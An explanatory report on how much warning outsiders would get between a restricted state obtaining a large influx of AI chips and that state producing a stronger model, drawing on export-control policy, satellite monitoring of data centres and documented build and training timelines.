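# Warning time between the arrival of AI chips and a visible jump in capability

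## What warning time means and how to count it

In defence planning, warning time is the interval between the moment a government recognises a threat and the moment the threat arrives. The concept also applies to advanced AI chips. If a country that export controls have kept short of these chips suddenly obtains a large number, it can use them to build stronger AI models, but only after months of work. Outsiders learn of the chips late and from scattered records. Warning time here runs from when outsiders recognise the new supply to when the stronger model built with it is complete. It is negative if they recognise the supply only after the model is complete.

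Warning time has a poor record in defence planning, where the idea began. A speech that the Australian Army (2026) published in May traces it to 1919, when the British Cabinet adopted the "Ten Year Rule", an assumption that Britain would have ten years' notice of a major war. Sharp defence cuts followed. Britain dropped the rule in 1932 but was still badly underprepared when war came seven years later. An Australian review of 1986 made much the same assumption. According to The Strategist's *Why defence warning time requires urgent attention*, such estimates rested on how long an adversary would need to develop "readily detectable capabilities". Once the adversary has those capabilities, only its intentions need to change, and they can change much faster. AI chips pose the older, easier problem of detecting capabilities as they are built up, because chips are physical goods that somebody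 has to ship and install, and an observer can in principle use the time this takes.

An AI chip is a processor that carries out a very large number of calculations at once. *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 forecasting project, explains that these chips handle AI far more effectively than ordinary processors do because most of the arithmetic in AI can run in parallel. Developers use large fleets of them to do research, to train models (the long computation that produces a model) and to run the finished models for users. *AI Chip Users*, a data series from the research group Epoch AI, adds up these uses for the biggest firms. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call chips "the fundamental substrate" of AI development in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They would rather track chips than hunt for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow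 while a hidden building may be hard to find.

The United States has restricted China's access to the best of these chips since October 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the stated aims are to sustain the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's development of competing capabilities, including in defence and intelligence. Chinese policy steers commercial technology towards military use, which makes it hard for licensing officials to tell civilian buyers from military ones. A restricted state is one that export controls bar from freely buying the most advanced AI chips, though in practice the evidence is about China. Export controls can also be eased. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, could sell its H200 chip in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's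 *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

An influx is a sudden, large addition to a restricted state's usable AI chips, whether by licence, smuggling or rental abroad. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and trails only in computing hardware. If so, an influx should bring a quick gain in capability, because everything else is already in place. McGuire points out that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, which is decent evidence, but only for one firm. Where other inputs are also missing, the gain would be smaller or take longer.

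There is no fixed size at which a delivery counts as large. McGuire estimates that the computing power behind a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If training runs last equally long, a delivery that could support a leading model in one year would have to be roughly four times bigger to do so in the next.

Such comparisons use two units. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number in a training run measures the run's size. To convert other chips into H100e, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. The specified rate for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100e. Performance in real use can differ from the specification.

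Total computation (FLOP) and speed (FLOP per second) are easy to confuse, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat them as two separate ways to set a limit in an AI agreement. Chips supply speed. Only chips that run for some time supply a total:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training

Epoch AI gives an example in an essay on how long it takes to expand computing power. A hundred H100s, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 30 percent of that, perform around 10^23 FLOP in two months. A thousand would perform around 10^24 in the same time, or finish the smaller job in about six days if the work divides cleanly. A developer can therefore use new chips for a bigger run or a faster one, and the faster one leaves observers less time.

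### From order to release

The events between a purchase and a stronger model in public view come in this order:

order → licence → shipment → arrival → installation → training → finished model → internal use → release

The licence step can be slow and leave a paper trail. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a company that wants to export H200-class chips to China must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay any American customer's order. An independent laboratory in the United States must also check each shipment, at least by sampling, before it leaves. Officials then decide case by case, where previously they presumed denial. Smuggled chips skip the licence step, and rented chips skip most of the chain because they are usually already in a working data centre.

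Epoch AI's sales figures aim to count chips at delivery, but Epoch cautions that chips may need more time before they come online. Installation time runs from delivery until the chips are linked into a cluster that can run a large job. Training time runs from then until the model is finished, including further training after the main run. A developer can skip the main run by using its new chips to further train a model it already has, in which case training time may be short.

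The developer first uses the finished model internally and may release it soon, later or never. Release delay is the time between when a developer has a capability and when outsiders can observe it.

Observers also face two lags. Publication lag is the time between an event, such as a shipment, and the appearance of the record that contains it. It usually depends on a timetable, such as a customs office's calendar or a company's reporting dates. Recognition lag is the further time until someone reads the record correctly as an influx. It depends on people and can be the longer of the two. For example, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a customs sign: a sudden surge in imports of high-performance chips, far beyond what a region's declared facilities are known to need. The import table shows the surge, but someone must also know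 what the facilities need and think to compare the two.

Evidence gives warning only if the people reading it believe it. The Hoover Institution (2026) cites the Tet Offensive of 1968, before which American analysts detected evidence of a Communist build-up but discounted it because they assumed such an attack would not happen. The harm came from the recognition lag, since the information was available.

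### The formula and its three outcomes

Counting everything from the day the chips arrive gives:

warning time = (installation time + training time) − (publication lag + recognition lag)

The first bracket is the time the restricted state needs to produce a model with the chips. The second is the time observers need to notice the chips. Both must start from the same day. If a record dates from shipment and the journey takes a month, the publication lag is a month shorter counted from arrival than from shipment. If there are several records, each has its own pair of lags, and the warning time depends on the earliest one that somebody reads correctly.

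If the two lags together are shorter than the installation time, observers recognise the influx before training starts, and the warning time is longer than the training time. If the lags are longer than installation but shorter than installation and training combined, observers recognise the influx during training, and the warning time is positive but shorter than the training time. If the lags are longer than installation and training combined, the model exists before anyone has understood where its computing power came from, and the warning time is negative.

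As an invented example, suppose the chips take four months to install and the model then takes three months to train. The model is ready seven months after the chips arrive.

| Observers recognise the influx after | Stage the developer has reached | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Halfway through installation | 5 months |
| 5 months | One month into training | 2 months |
| 12 months | Model finished five months ago | −5 months |

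Warning time depends as much on the developer's speed as on the observers'. If installation takes two months instead of four and the observers are no faster, the middle case falls from two months of warning to none, because the model is ready on the day they recognise the influx. Outsiders rarely know a developer's schedule, so before the event they can only estimate a range for the warning time.

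Wasil and colleagues define early detection as detection before a nation achieves "any meaningful unauthorized advantage" in advanced AI. They are writing about treaty violations, and they borrow the idea of early warning signs from plans for nuclear control, but their standard also applies here. If the advantage arrives with the finished model, recognition during training still counts as early. But a working cluster is arguably already an advantage, since its owner can run existing models on it at once. On that view, only recognition before training counts. The formula uses the more generous standard, because its end point is the finished model.

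In *Strategic Warning*, the American warning analyst Cynthia Grabo held that it is wrong to expect the evidence of a military attack to improve as the attack nears. The most visible signs are the big troop deployments and supply movements, which often begin weeks or months ahead. The last steps, such as staff conferences and final orders, require little open activity, and there may even be an apparent lull. The parallel with AI chips is loose, but it seems right in one respect. Chip deliveries and building work happen partly in the open, while a training run takes place inside an existing building. An observer who misses the deliveries may get no equally clear sign until the model appears.

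### Release delay and pre-arrival signs

The formula stops at the finished model, which outsiders may not be able to see. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, much of the best information about the automation of AI research stays inside the companies, so progress could speed up with little warning to government or public. Release delay therefore runs as a second clock, which starts when the first one stops. Observers who know only what the public knows will measure their warning against the release, and this flatters them:

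apparent warning = warning time + release delay

If the invented example also has a release delay of two months, the model exists at month seven and outsiders can first examine it at month nine. An analyst who recognises the influx at month eight is a month ahead of the release but a month behind the model's completion, and the developer may already have set the model to work on the next one. In the twelve-month case, the release comes three months before anyone has read the chip records correctly, so the model itself becomes the first sign of the influx, provided that someone infers the influx from it.

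Some evidence, such as a licence, an order, a tender or a building site, appears before the chips arrive. These pre-arrival signs make the publication lag negative. If a licence becomes public three months before the chips arrive and an analyst needs one month to grasp its importance, the two lags add up to minus two months. In the same example, the developer needs seven months to install the chips and train a model, so subtracting minus two months lengthens the warning to nine months.

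The signs that give these extra months of warning are less certain. A licence permits a sale that may never take place, and a building site can stand empty or serve some other purpose. Plans are also often delayed. Grabo cites a study of 162 planned military operations with a set date, of which about 44 percent ran late. Delay gives observers more time but makes them less inclined to use it. In 1939 and 1940 a well-placed German source told the Dutch of nearly every date Hitler set for attacking them, and Hitler is said to have postponed the attack 29 times. The source gave a week's notice of the real date, but the Dutch did not alert their forces. Similarly, an analyst who announces an influx with every new licence, only for shipments to stall, may be ignored when the chips do arrive.

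## Three views: warning before, during or only after the gain

The formula for warning time works for any set of delays, but people disagree about how long the delays would be. There are arguments for each of its three outcomes. The early view is that outsiders would recognise an influx of chips before training began. The ambiguity view is that they would notice signs in time, but the signs would fit several explanations, and the chips would already be in use by the time they were confident. The late view is that they would learn of the influx only once the model existed.

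Nobody has argued for any of the three views in quite this form. The arguments come mostly from debates about how countries could verify a treaty that limits AI and how a state could deter a rival from racing to superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field). A major limitation in applying them here is that a treaty can oblige owners to declare their chips and let inspectors into data centres, while a country that only restricts its exports has few such rights abroad. Methods that need no cooperation, such as satellite photography, carry over best.

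### The early view

The early view starts from the fact that chips are physical goods. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make computing hardware easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models: outsiders can detect it, sellers can withhold it, anyone can count it in fairly objective units, and only a few firms can make it. Unlike an algorithm, which people can copy endlessly, a chip can be in only one country at a time.

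According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. With so few producers, analysts can estimate total output, and a large new flow of chips to one country should show up in someone's accounts.

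The chips then need buildings and power. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, come close to the early view. They defend Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal under which states would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed about to give its owner overwhelming power. The threat works only if states can see the projects. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that leading AI development takes billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to put underground easily. They are arguing that an enemy could attack these buildings, but satellites can also photograph them because they are above ground. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is more explicit about timing. He calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event", which can produce evidence before the model is complete.

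Outsiders already do much of this work. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts use satellite images to follow a site from land clearing to finished roofs. They recognise an AI data centre by its combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. They use the type, number and size of the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers can draw, and from that the number of chips. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a new one could appear in images many months before its chips arrive.

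The method also works in China. *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's profile of a data centre in Inner Mongolia, estimates that the site holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips and projects 141,000 by early 2028. Those chips are Huawei's own rather than imported, but the cooling equipment would reveal imported chips just as well.

Finally, the case requires customs offices and companies to publish their figures, and somebody to read them, before the developer can install the chips and train a model. For licensed exports, anyone who knows the size of a planned sale can forecast its effect on computing power before any chips ship. McGuire, for example, calculated that exports of three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

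Buildings are the weaker half of the early view. Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing power on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent, and most of its sites are in the United States. Scher and Thiergart give three reasons for their preference for tracking chips:

- A state that already has the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. Each cluster would draw about 6 megawatts (MW), roughly as much as 5,500 American homes.
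- The chips are what a rule about AI is really aimed at. More than 80 percent of data-centre power went to other work when they wrote in 2024, so a rule covering every medium-sized data centre would sweep in many sites with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. Inspectors who got inside would end up looking for AI chips anyway.
- Fewer than 20 factories make AI chips, so monitoring production is comparatively easy.

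They would still watch construction. Their advice keeps the early view plausible despite the gaps in satellite coverage, but makes it depend entirely on sales and production records, which help only with chips that stay in those records.

### The ambiguity view

Jason Ross Arnold comes closest to the ambiguity view in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critique of MAIM. He imagines that the United States sees China stockpiling high-end chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. American officials might then sabotage a harmless project. He worries equally that American agencies could miss a real advance. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, not of their proposal in particular. That may be a fair defence of MAIM,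 but in making it they concede that visibility could be poor.

A jump in chip imports has at least four explanations other than a push for a stronger model, including stockpiling and resale in another country. Chips bound for a warehouse produce the same customs entry as chips bound for a data centre, and the absence of new cooling equipment is weak evidence of stockpiling until the buyer has had time to install it.

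The jump may also be ordinary growth. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A site twice as large as any before it would look alarming in isolation, but the trend would produce one in seven months.

The fourth explanation is inference, which means running finished models for users. Most AI computing power already goes to inference, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, so an observer who assumes this explanation will usually be right. But it is less reassuring than it used to be, because developers now also use chips suited to inference to build leading models, as Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* explains in its discussion of one such Nvidia chip. These chips generate artificial training data and do much of the computation in reinforcement learning, where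 a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards.

Closer observation of the buildings does not settle how the chips are used. Daley notes that one cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay about AI companies, says that data centres serving weak models to consumers look very similar to those running powerful models internally. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* defends satellite images as a way to check construction progress and roughly estimate capacity, but accepts that they cannot show the chips inside. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* concludes that the American government cannot know how China uses its computing power without finding out who the customers are.

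An invented example shows how an analyst can use up the warning time waiting for ambiguous signs to accumulate. Suppose the analyst starts with odds of one to four, or a probability of 20 percent, that there is a push for a stronger model. Each sign is twice as likely if there is such a push as if there is not, so it doubles the odds. The probability rises to 33 percent after one sign, 50 percent after two and 80 percent after four. If the first sign appears two months after the chips arrive and the others follow at monthly intervals, the analyst reaches 80 percent in month five. A developer that needs four months to install the chips has by then been training for a month. The analyst would need even longer if the signs were not independent, because four news articles that all rely on the same customs table count as only one sign.

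The ambiguity view is much more convincing about the gain in capability than about the chips, because it treats whether an influx has occurred and what it will yield as one question. Resale or ordinary growth would mean that there was no influx. Chips that a company buys for inference still add to the country's usable chips, so they are an influx, even though their effect on future models is uncertain. An observer could therefore recognise an influx early and stay unsure for months about what it would yield.

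### The late view

No author claims that outsiders would always learn of an influx too late. The argument for late warning draws mainly on Koopmanschap and Barten, who ask at what size of facility each method of enforcing an AI agreement stops working. They divide enforcement into three tasks: checking that monitored chips obey the rules, ensuring that new chips enter monitoring, and finding undeclared facilities. They expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls. Inspectors can check known chips one at a time, whatever the size of the cluster, and a handful of factories produce the new ones. But a smaller hidden facility has fewer distinguishing features and is harder to tell apart from the many ordinary buildings of its size.

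| Size of facility | Power | Cooling equipment outside | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | Very, for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled units on the roof or a pad | Resembles a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small condensers beside a 12-metre container | Resembles ordinary air conditioning |

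Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. Electricity records do not solve this problem, because there are many more small sites to check and an owner can avoid the records by generating power on site. The two researchers cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

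The 10 MW figure rests on thin evidence, as they acknowledge. It comes from one program for classifying satellite images, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. The largest of those four drew 3.2 MW, so on this test the limit could lie anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Cooling towers, the feature that best identifies a data centre, make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, which suggests a limit towards the upper end of that range. Intelligence agencies may also be able to find smaller sites than open research suggests.

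An influx is large by definition, so the late view also depends on a way to use many small sites together. Scher and Thiergart describe distributed training, in which separate data centres work on the same model over a network. Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centres. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would have 100,000 in total, and each site would be below the 10 MW mark. Scher and Thiergart suppose that splitting the work might cost 30 percent more than doing it in one place, which a determined state could easily afford.

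Koopmanschap and Barten think that roughly a million leading AI chips are unaccounted for. Of the 20.2 million worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remaining 4.5 million is traceable too. The million chips are a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, not evidence that one exists. They think even a facility of 100,000 H100e would be difficult to hide, though they can't rule one out. A million chips split into clusters of 5,000 would fill 200 sites.

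In their scheme, hidden facilities are a problem mainly at the beginning. Once officials track every new chip from the factory, nobody can add to the hidden stock, and the search ends when they have found what was there at the start. If export controls leak, however, each smuggled batch adds to the hidden stock, so the search, which is the task most likely to fail, goes on indefinitely. A search for hidden facilities also misses rented chips, because they sit in a foreign data centre that may be well known. Epoch AI says it sometimes does not know who uses a site, since rental deals are often secret.

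If no record shows the chips, the first firm evidence may be an indictment for smuggling or the model itself. Before an executive order of October 2023 required companies to give notice, the American government typically learned of advanced new models only after their public announcement, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Most of those models came from American companies, so the government would probably learn no sooner of a rival country's models.

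*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reaches the opposite conclusion about hidden training. It considers a treaty that would require registration of any cluster above 16 H100e, or with as much memory as 16 H100s. To stay below those limits, a cheat would need tens of thousands of tiny sites, each visited by technicians. MIRI judges it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret, because somebody would probably talk and inspectors who found one site might trace its connections to the rest. But the cheat needs so many sites only because the treaty's limits are so low. Without the treaty, twenty sites of 5,000 chips would be enough, far fewer people would know about them, and there would be no foreign inspectors.

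A better objection to the late view is that the bigger the gain a restricted state wants, the more chips it has to hide. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. That helps a state that wants one particular dangerous ability, but it does much less for a state that wants to catch up with the leaders, who benefit from better algorithms too and whose training runs keep growing.

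### Where the views part

The three views differ on five points: how fast a developer can use new chips, how fast records appear, what share of the chips arrives through hidden routes, what can be learned from a model release, and how much warning is needed to respond.

Observers have the most time if the developer must build a data centre and then train a model from scratch. They have less if the developer installs the chips in a working data centre and improves an existing model, which typically takes much less computing power. Daley notes that a developer can make a still quicker gain by letting a model compute for longer on each answer, which may add abilities without a new training run. In that case, any warning comes only from the time it takes to install the chips.

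People can agree about when records appear and still disagree about how much warning they give. Supporters of the early view would count the time until the first sign that somebody reads correctly. Supporters of the ambiguity view would count until the sign that settles the matter, which was the fourth in the invented calculation. If the chips are missing from the records, as supporters of the late view believe, publishing the records faster makes no difference.

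Each view could be right about part of the same influx, depending on how many of the chips arrive by hidden routes. Suppose a state receives 100,000 chips under licence and another 100,000 by smuggling. Observers who see only the licensed chips may recognise the influx promptly but still expect half the developer's actual computing power. At the growth rate McGuire gives for leading training runs, 4.2-fold a year, a factor of two equals just under six months of progress. The licensed chips might also help hide the smuggled ones, since observers would already expect a busy new data centre.

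A model release is the last chance to correct such an error, but outsiders cannot tell from a model's strength alone how many chips went into it. Arnold's example is R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost much less to develop than leading American models, and its developers gave part of the credit to better algorithms. Senior American officials said they were surprised. An unexpectedly good model may therefore be the result of more chips, better methods or both. If the developer keeps the model for its own use, outsiders may be able to judge it only by its effects, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that these may not be evident before the model has done harm or given its owner an unfair advantage.

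How much warning a government needs depends on what it intends to do. Two months might be enough to suspend an export licence but not to negotiate an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja think that the step from fully automated AI research to superintelligence would take months to years, which would leave time for sabotage. They are replying to David Abecassis, who argues that rapid AI-driven progress could take only days to weeks. Daley says that a system that detects a forbidden training run only after somebody has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the red lines for AI development are unclear and hard to monitor. If so, a government could learn of an influx of chips months ahead and still have no agreed point at which to act.

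## How long delivered chips take to produce a stronger model

Observers get at most as much warning as the time a developer needs to install the chips and train a model, unless some sign appears before the chips arrive. In the best-documented case, which was in the United States, this took 6 to 7.5 months. A developer that already has a powered building and a good model could probably show some gain in about two months, while one that must first build a data centre could need more than two years.

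### Installation in a ready hall

H200s usually reach a data centre in servers of eight chips each. Technicians mount the servers in racks, connect them to power and cooling, cable everything into one network and test the system until it can run a long job. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputers, describes racks of 64 chips at Colossus, the data centre xAI opened in Memphis in 2024. At that density, 10,000 chips fill about 160 racks and 100,000 fill nearly 1,600.

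Epoch AI assumes by default that large American sites begin operating 150 days after the roof is finished. This allows time for the interior fit-out, the racks and the network. If there is still no sign of cooling or power after 150 days, Epoch AI sets a later date. Chips normally arrive partway through the fit-out, so installing them in a finished hall should take less than 150 days.

Elsewhere Epoch AI assumes a delay of about three months. It allows one quarter between the sale of chips and their deployment when it has to guess which chips a site holds, and three months to fill a completed building at Huawei's Horinger data centre. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports that the first racks reached the site in Abilene, Texas, in June 2025, and that the site's first building, with about 127,000 H100e, was fully running by late September. But Epoch AI chose that end date partly because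 it thought three months would be enough, so Abilene only weakly confirms the assumption.

xAI's Colossus is the fastest documented case. Musk announced that xAI had brought 100,000 H100s online in 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). According to NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and the network, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Musk said training began on July 22, so the first rack must have arrived around July 3. The other dates below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and two Tom's Hardware reports on xAI's model Grok 3, *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* and *Elon Musk's Grok 3 is now available, beats ChatGPT in some benchmarks* (2025).

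| Date | Event | Time since first rack |
|---|---|---|
| April 24, 2024 | Work starts on a former Electrolux factory | – |
| About July 3 | First rack arrives | 0 |
| July 22 | First training | 19 days |
| August 11 | About 25,000 chips running | 6 weeks |
| September 2 | About 100,000 chips running | 2 months |
| Early January 2025 | Main training of Grok 3 complete | 6 months |
| Mid-February 2025 | Grok 3 released | 7.5 months |

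The first training, after 19 days, must have used only a small part of the final 100,000-chip cluster. Lockwood notes that the site had only 8 megawatts (MW) of power in July 2024. Epoch AI gives 139 MW for the full cluster, and at that rate 8 MW would run fewer than 6,000 chips, though portable gas generators may have supplied more power. Colossus therefore suggests an installation time of about three weeks for several thousand chips and two months for 100,000.

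xAI worked with standard parts. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* describes a repeatable block of servers, liquid cooling and Ethernet networking, which the company could add again and again. The company says it used this method to double the cluster in about 92 more days. Epoch AI does not count 200,000 chips as online until February 17, 2025, five and a half months after the first 100,000. The gap may reflect when the work began, or what xAI meant by finished.

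Most buyers are slower. Futurum Group's *62% of Data Center Semiconductor Buyers Take 4 or More Months* (2026) reports a survey of 824 decision-makers for data-centre chips. Of these, 61.8 percent needed at least four months to get from purchase to a new cluster's first useful output, 23.3 percent needed at least six, and only 6.2 percent needed less than two. These figures overstate installation time as defined here because they start at purchase. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes around half a year, including negotiation and delivery. The survey also covers ordinary companies, which have less practice than an AI developer.

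Futurum Group blames the delay mainly on software, which buyers must adapt to the new chips and test. A Chinese developer that receives H200s should have less of this trouble, because it would be returning to tools it knows. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

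Faults become a bigger problem as the cluster grows, because thousands of chips work in step during training and one failure can stop them all. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 44,000 failures over three months of jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Engineers could usually trace a fault with a clear error message within 2 to 15 minutes. One stalled job took them over an hour and a half to diagnose, and they needed more than eight hours of testing to find the machines with a chip that was giving wrong results without an error message.

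ByteDance nevertheless kept a three-month job on 9,600 chips doing useful work 97 percent of the time, so it lost about three days to interruptions. This is good evidence that at least one Chinese company can run roughly 10,000 chips without much delay. It is weaker evidence about much larger clusters, which may fail more often. Wan and colleagues cite Meta's rate of one hardware failure every 2.78 hours on about 16,000 chips. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 chips would have one every 27 minutes and 600,000 would have one every four and a half minutes, which is often less time than engineers need to find the fault. A developer with that many chips would need software that works around failures, or would have to split the chips among several jobs.

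A cluster that already works needs almost no installation. In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus, which has more than 220,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes Anthropic had started using the cluster by June 1, less than four weeks after the announcement.

### Chips that wait for a hall

If no powered hall is free, the wait depends on construction time. The large sites that Epoch AI follows take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI found that buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation, and it estimates 550 days for a similar building at Huawei's campus in Wuhu.

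xAI has again been much faster. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, report that it bought the site for a second Memphis data centre in March 2025 and had about 200 MW of cooling there by August, which took its rivals 15 months. Like the first Colossus, this was a conversion of an existing building. A state with empty factories and spare electricity could try the same.

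Colossus is one example of how much power a large influx of chips needs. Epoch AI estimates that its computers needed 278 MW when it held 200,000 H100s and H200s, or 1.39 kilowatts per chip.

600,000 chips × 1.39 kW per chip = 834 MW, or about 0.83 GW

Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent to the computers' power demand, so the sites would need 1.0 to 1.25 GW in all. The Horinger data centre has 170 MW for its computers, so 600,000 H200s would need nearly five data centres of that size. Abilene, at 824 MW, is almost the right size, and Epoch estimates that Abilene's last two buildings began operating in November 2026, 29 months after the land was cleared. But 10,000 H200s need only about 14 MW, which a developer could plausibly find in its existing halls.

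The developer could also make room by removing older or weaker chips. At Horinger, Huawei's chips supply 81,000 H100e from 170 MW, and the same power would run about 122,000 H200s. Filling the site with H200s would add only about 41,000 H100e unless the Huawei chips were powered elsewhere. An analyst who adds the imports to the old total would overstate the gain.

Even installed chips may sit idle for lack of cooling or power. In September 2025, xAI was replacing the cooling equipment at Colossus, and a new substation was not yet connected. Epoch AI therefore cut its estimate of the site's usable computing power from 276,000 H100e to 209,000, although the chips were still in place. It did not restore the estimate until November.

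### How long training takes

Once the cluster works, the developer starts the main training run, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. The developer then trains it further on selected examples, applies reinforcement learning and tests it. Main runs have recently taken about two to four months. Wan and colleagues give 54 days for Meta's Llama 3, on 16,384 H100s. A member of Epoch AI, commenting on *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, says large runs take up to 90 days and gives Llama 3 as an example. The two figures may cover different parts of the work. Grok 3's main run finished about four months after Colossus reached 100,000 chips.

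Epoch AI estimates that xAI's next model, Grok 4, took a total of 246 million H100-hours to train, which is 51 days on 200,000 chips. The estimate depends on vague statements from xAI, and 51 days is best read as a minimum because the company may not have used every chip all the time.

Training runs for leading language models have also grown longer, by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. It expects the growth to stop at around nine months, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms and still end up with a better model. This argument is weaker in a restricted state, where a developer that doubts it will ever get better chips has less reason to wait and may accept a longer run.

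Training after the main run has lately added several weeks. On May 25, 2026, Musk said that a model with 1.5 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) had finished its main training, was being fine-tuned and would then go through reinforcement learning. He expected a release in two to three weeks, according to Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026), a vendor's blog post that quotes him. The model was in service as Grok 4.5 by July 18, according to Basenor's *xAI's 2T Model* (2026), so the remaining work took less than eight weeks. It took about six weeks for Grok 3. Both figures include any release delay, so the training itself may have finished sooner.

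These runs succeeded, but others have taken longer than planned. xAI planned to launch Grok 5 by the end of 2025, according to R&D World. The model was still training at Colossus 2 in May 2026, according to a SpaceX share-offering document that Willison (2026) quotes, ten months after the first racks reached the site in July 2025. This isn't a clean measurement, since xAI kept expanding the site and trained other models in the meantime, but it shows that installing chips quickly does not guarantee a new model soon afterward.

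*Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argues more generally that new chips are slow to yield their full benefit. It says that models large enough to make full use of 2024's clusters of 100,000 H100s appeared only in late 2025, probably with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5. This is an informed guess, because neither company publishes the size of its models. If it is right, the industry needed about a year to get the full benefit of its new chips, though it had stronger models well before then.

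Part of the delay comes from experiments. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains that developers want to be sure of their algorithms before they commit to a long, expensive run. Grok 4 may show what happens when a developer gets this wrong. Its main run used more data than that of any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, and some suspect that it lacked their algorithmic improvements. A developer that puts a sudden delivery of chips straight into one giant run risks the same result.

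### What the chips could compute

An H200 can perform about 9.89×10^14 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in the 16-bit format common in training. At 35 percent of that speed, one chip performs 2.7×10^21 FLOP in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds.

For comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters (those it uses for each piece of text) and was trained on 33 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), according to the developer's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the product of these two numbers, which gives about 9.7×10^24 FLOP for the main run. The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5×10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI.

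| H200s running for 90 days | Total FLOP | Compared with DeepSeek V4-Pro | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.7×10^25 | 2.8 times | 5 percent |
| 100,000 | 2.7×10^26 | 28 times | 54 percent |
| 600,000 | 1.6×10^27 | 166 times | 3.2 times |

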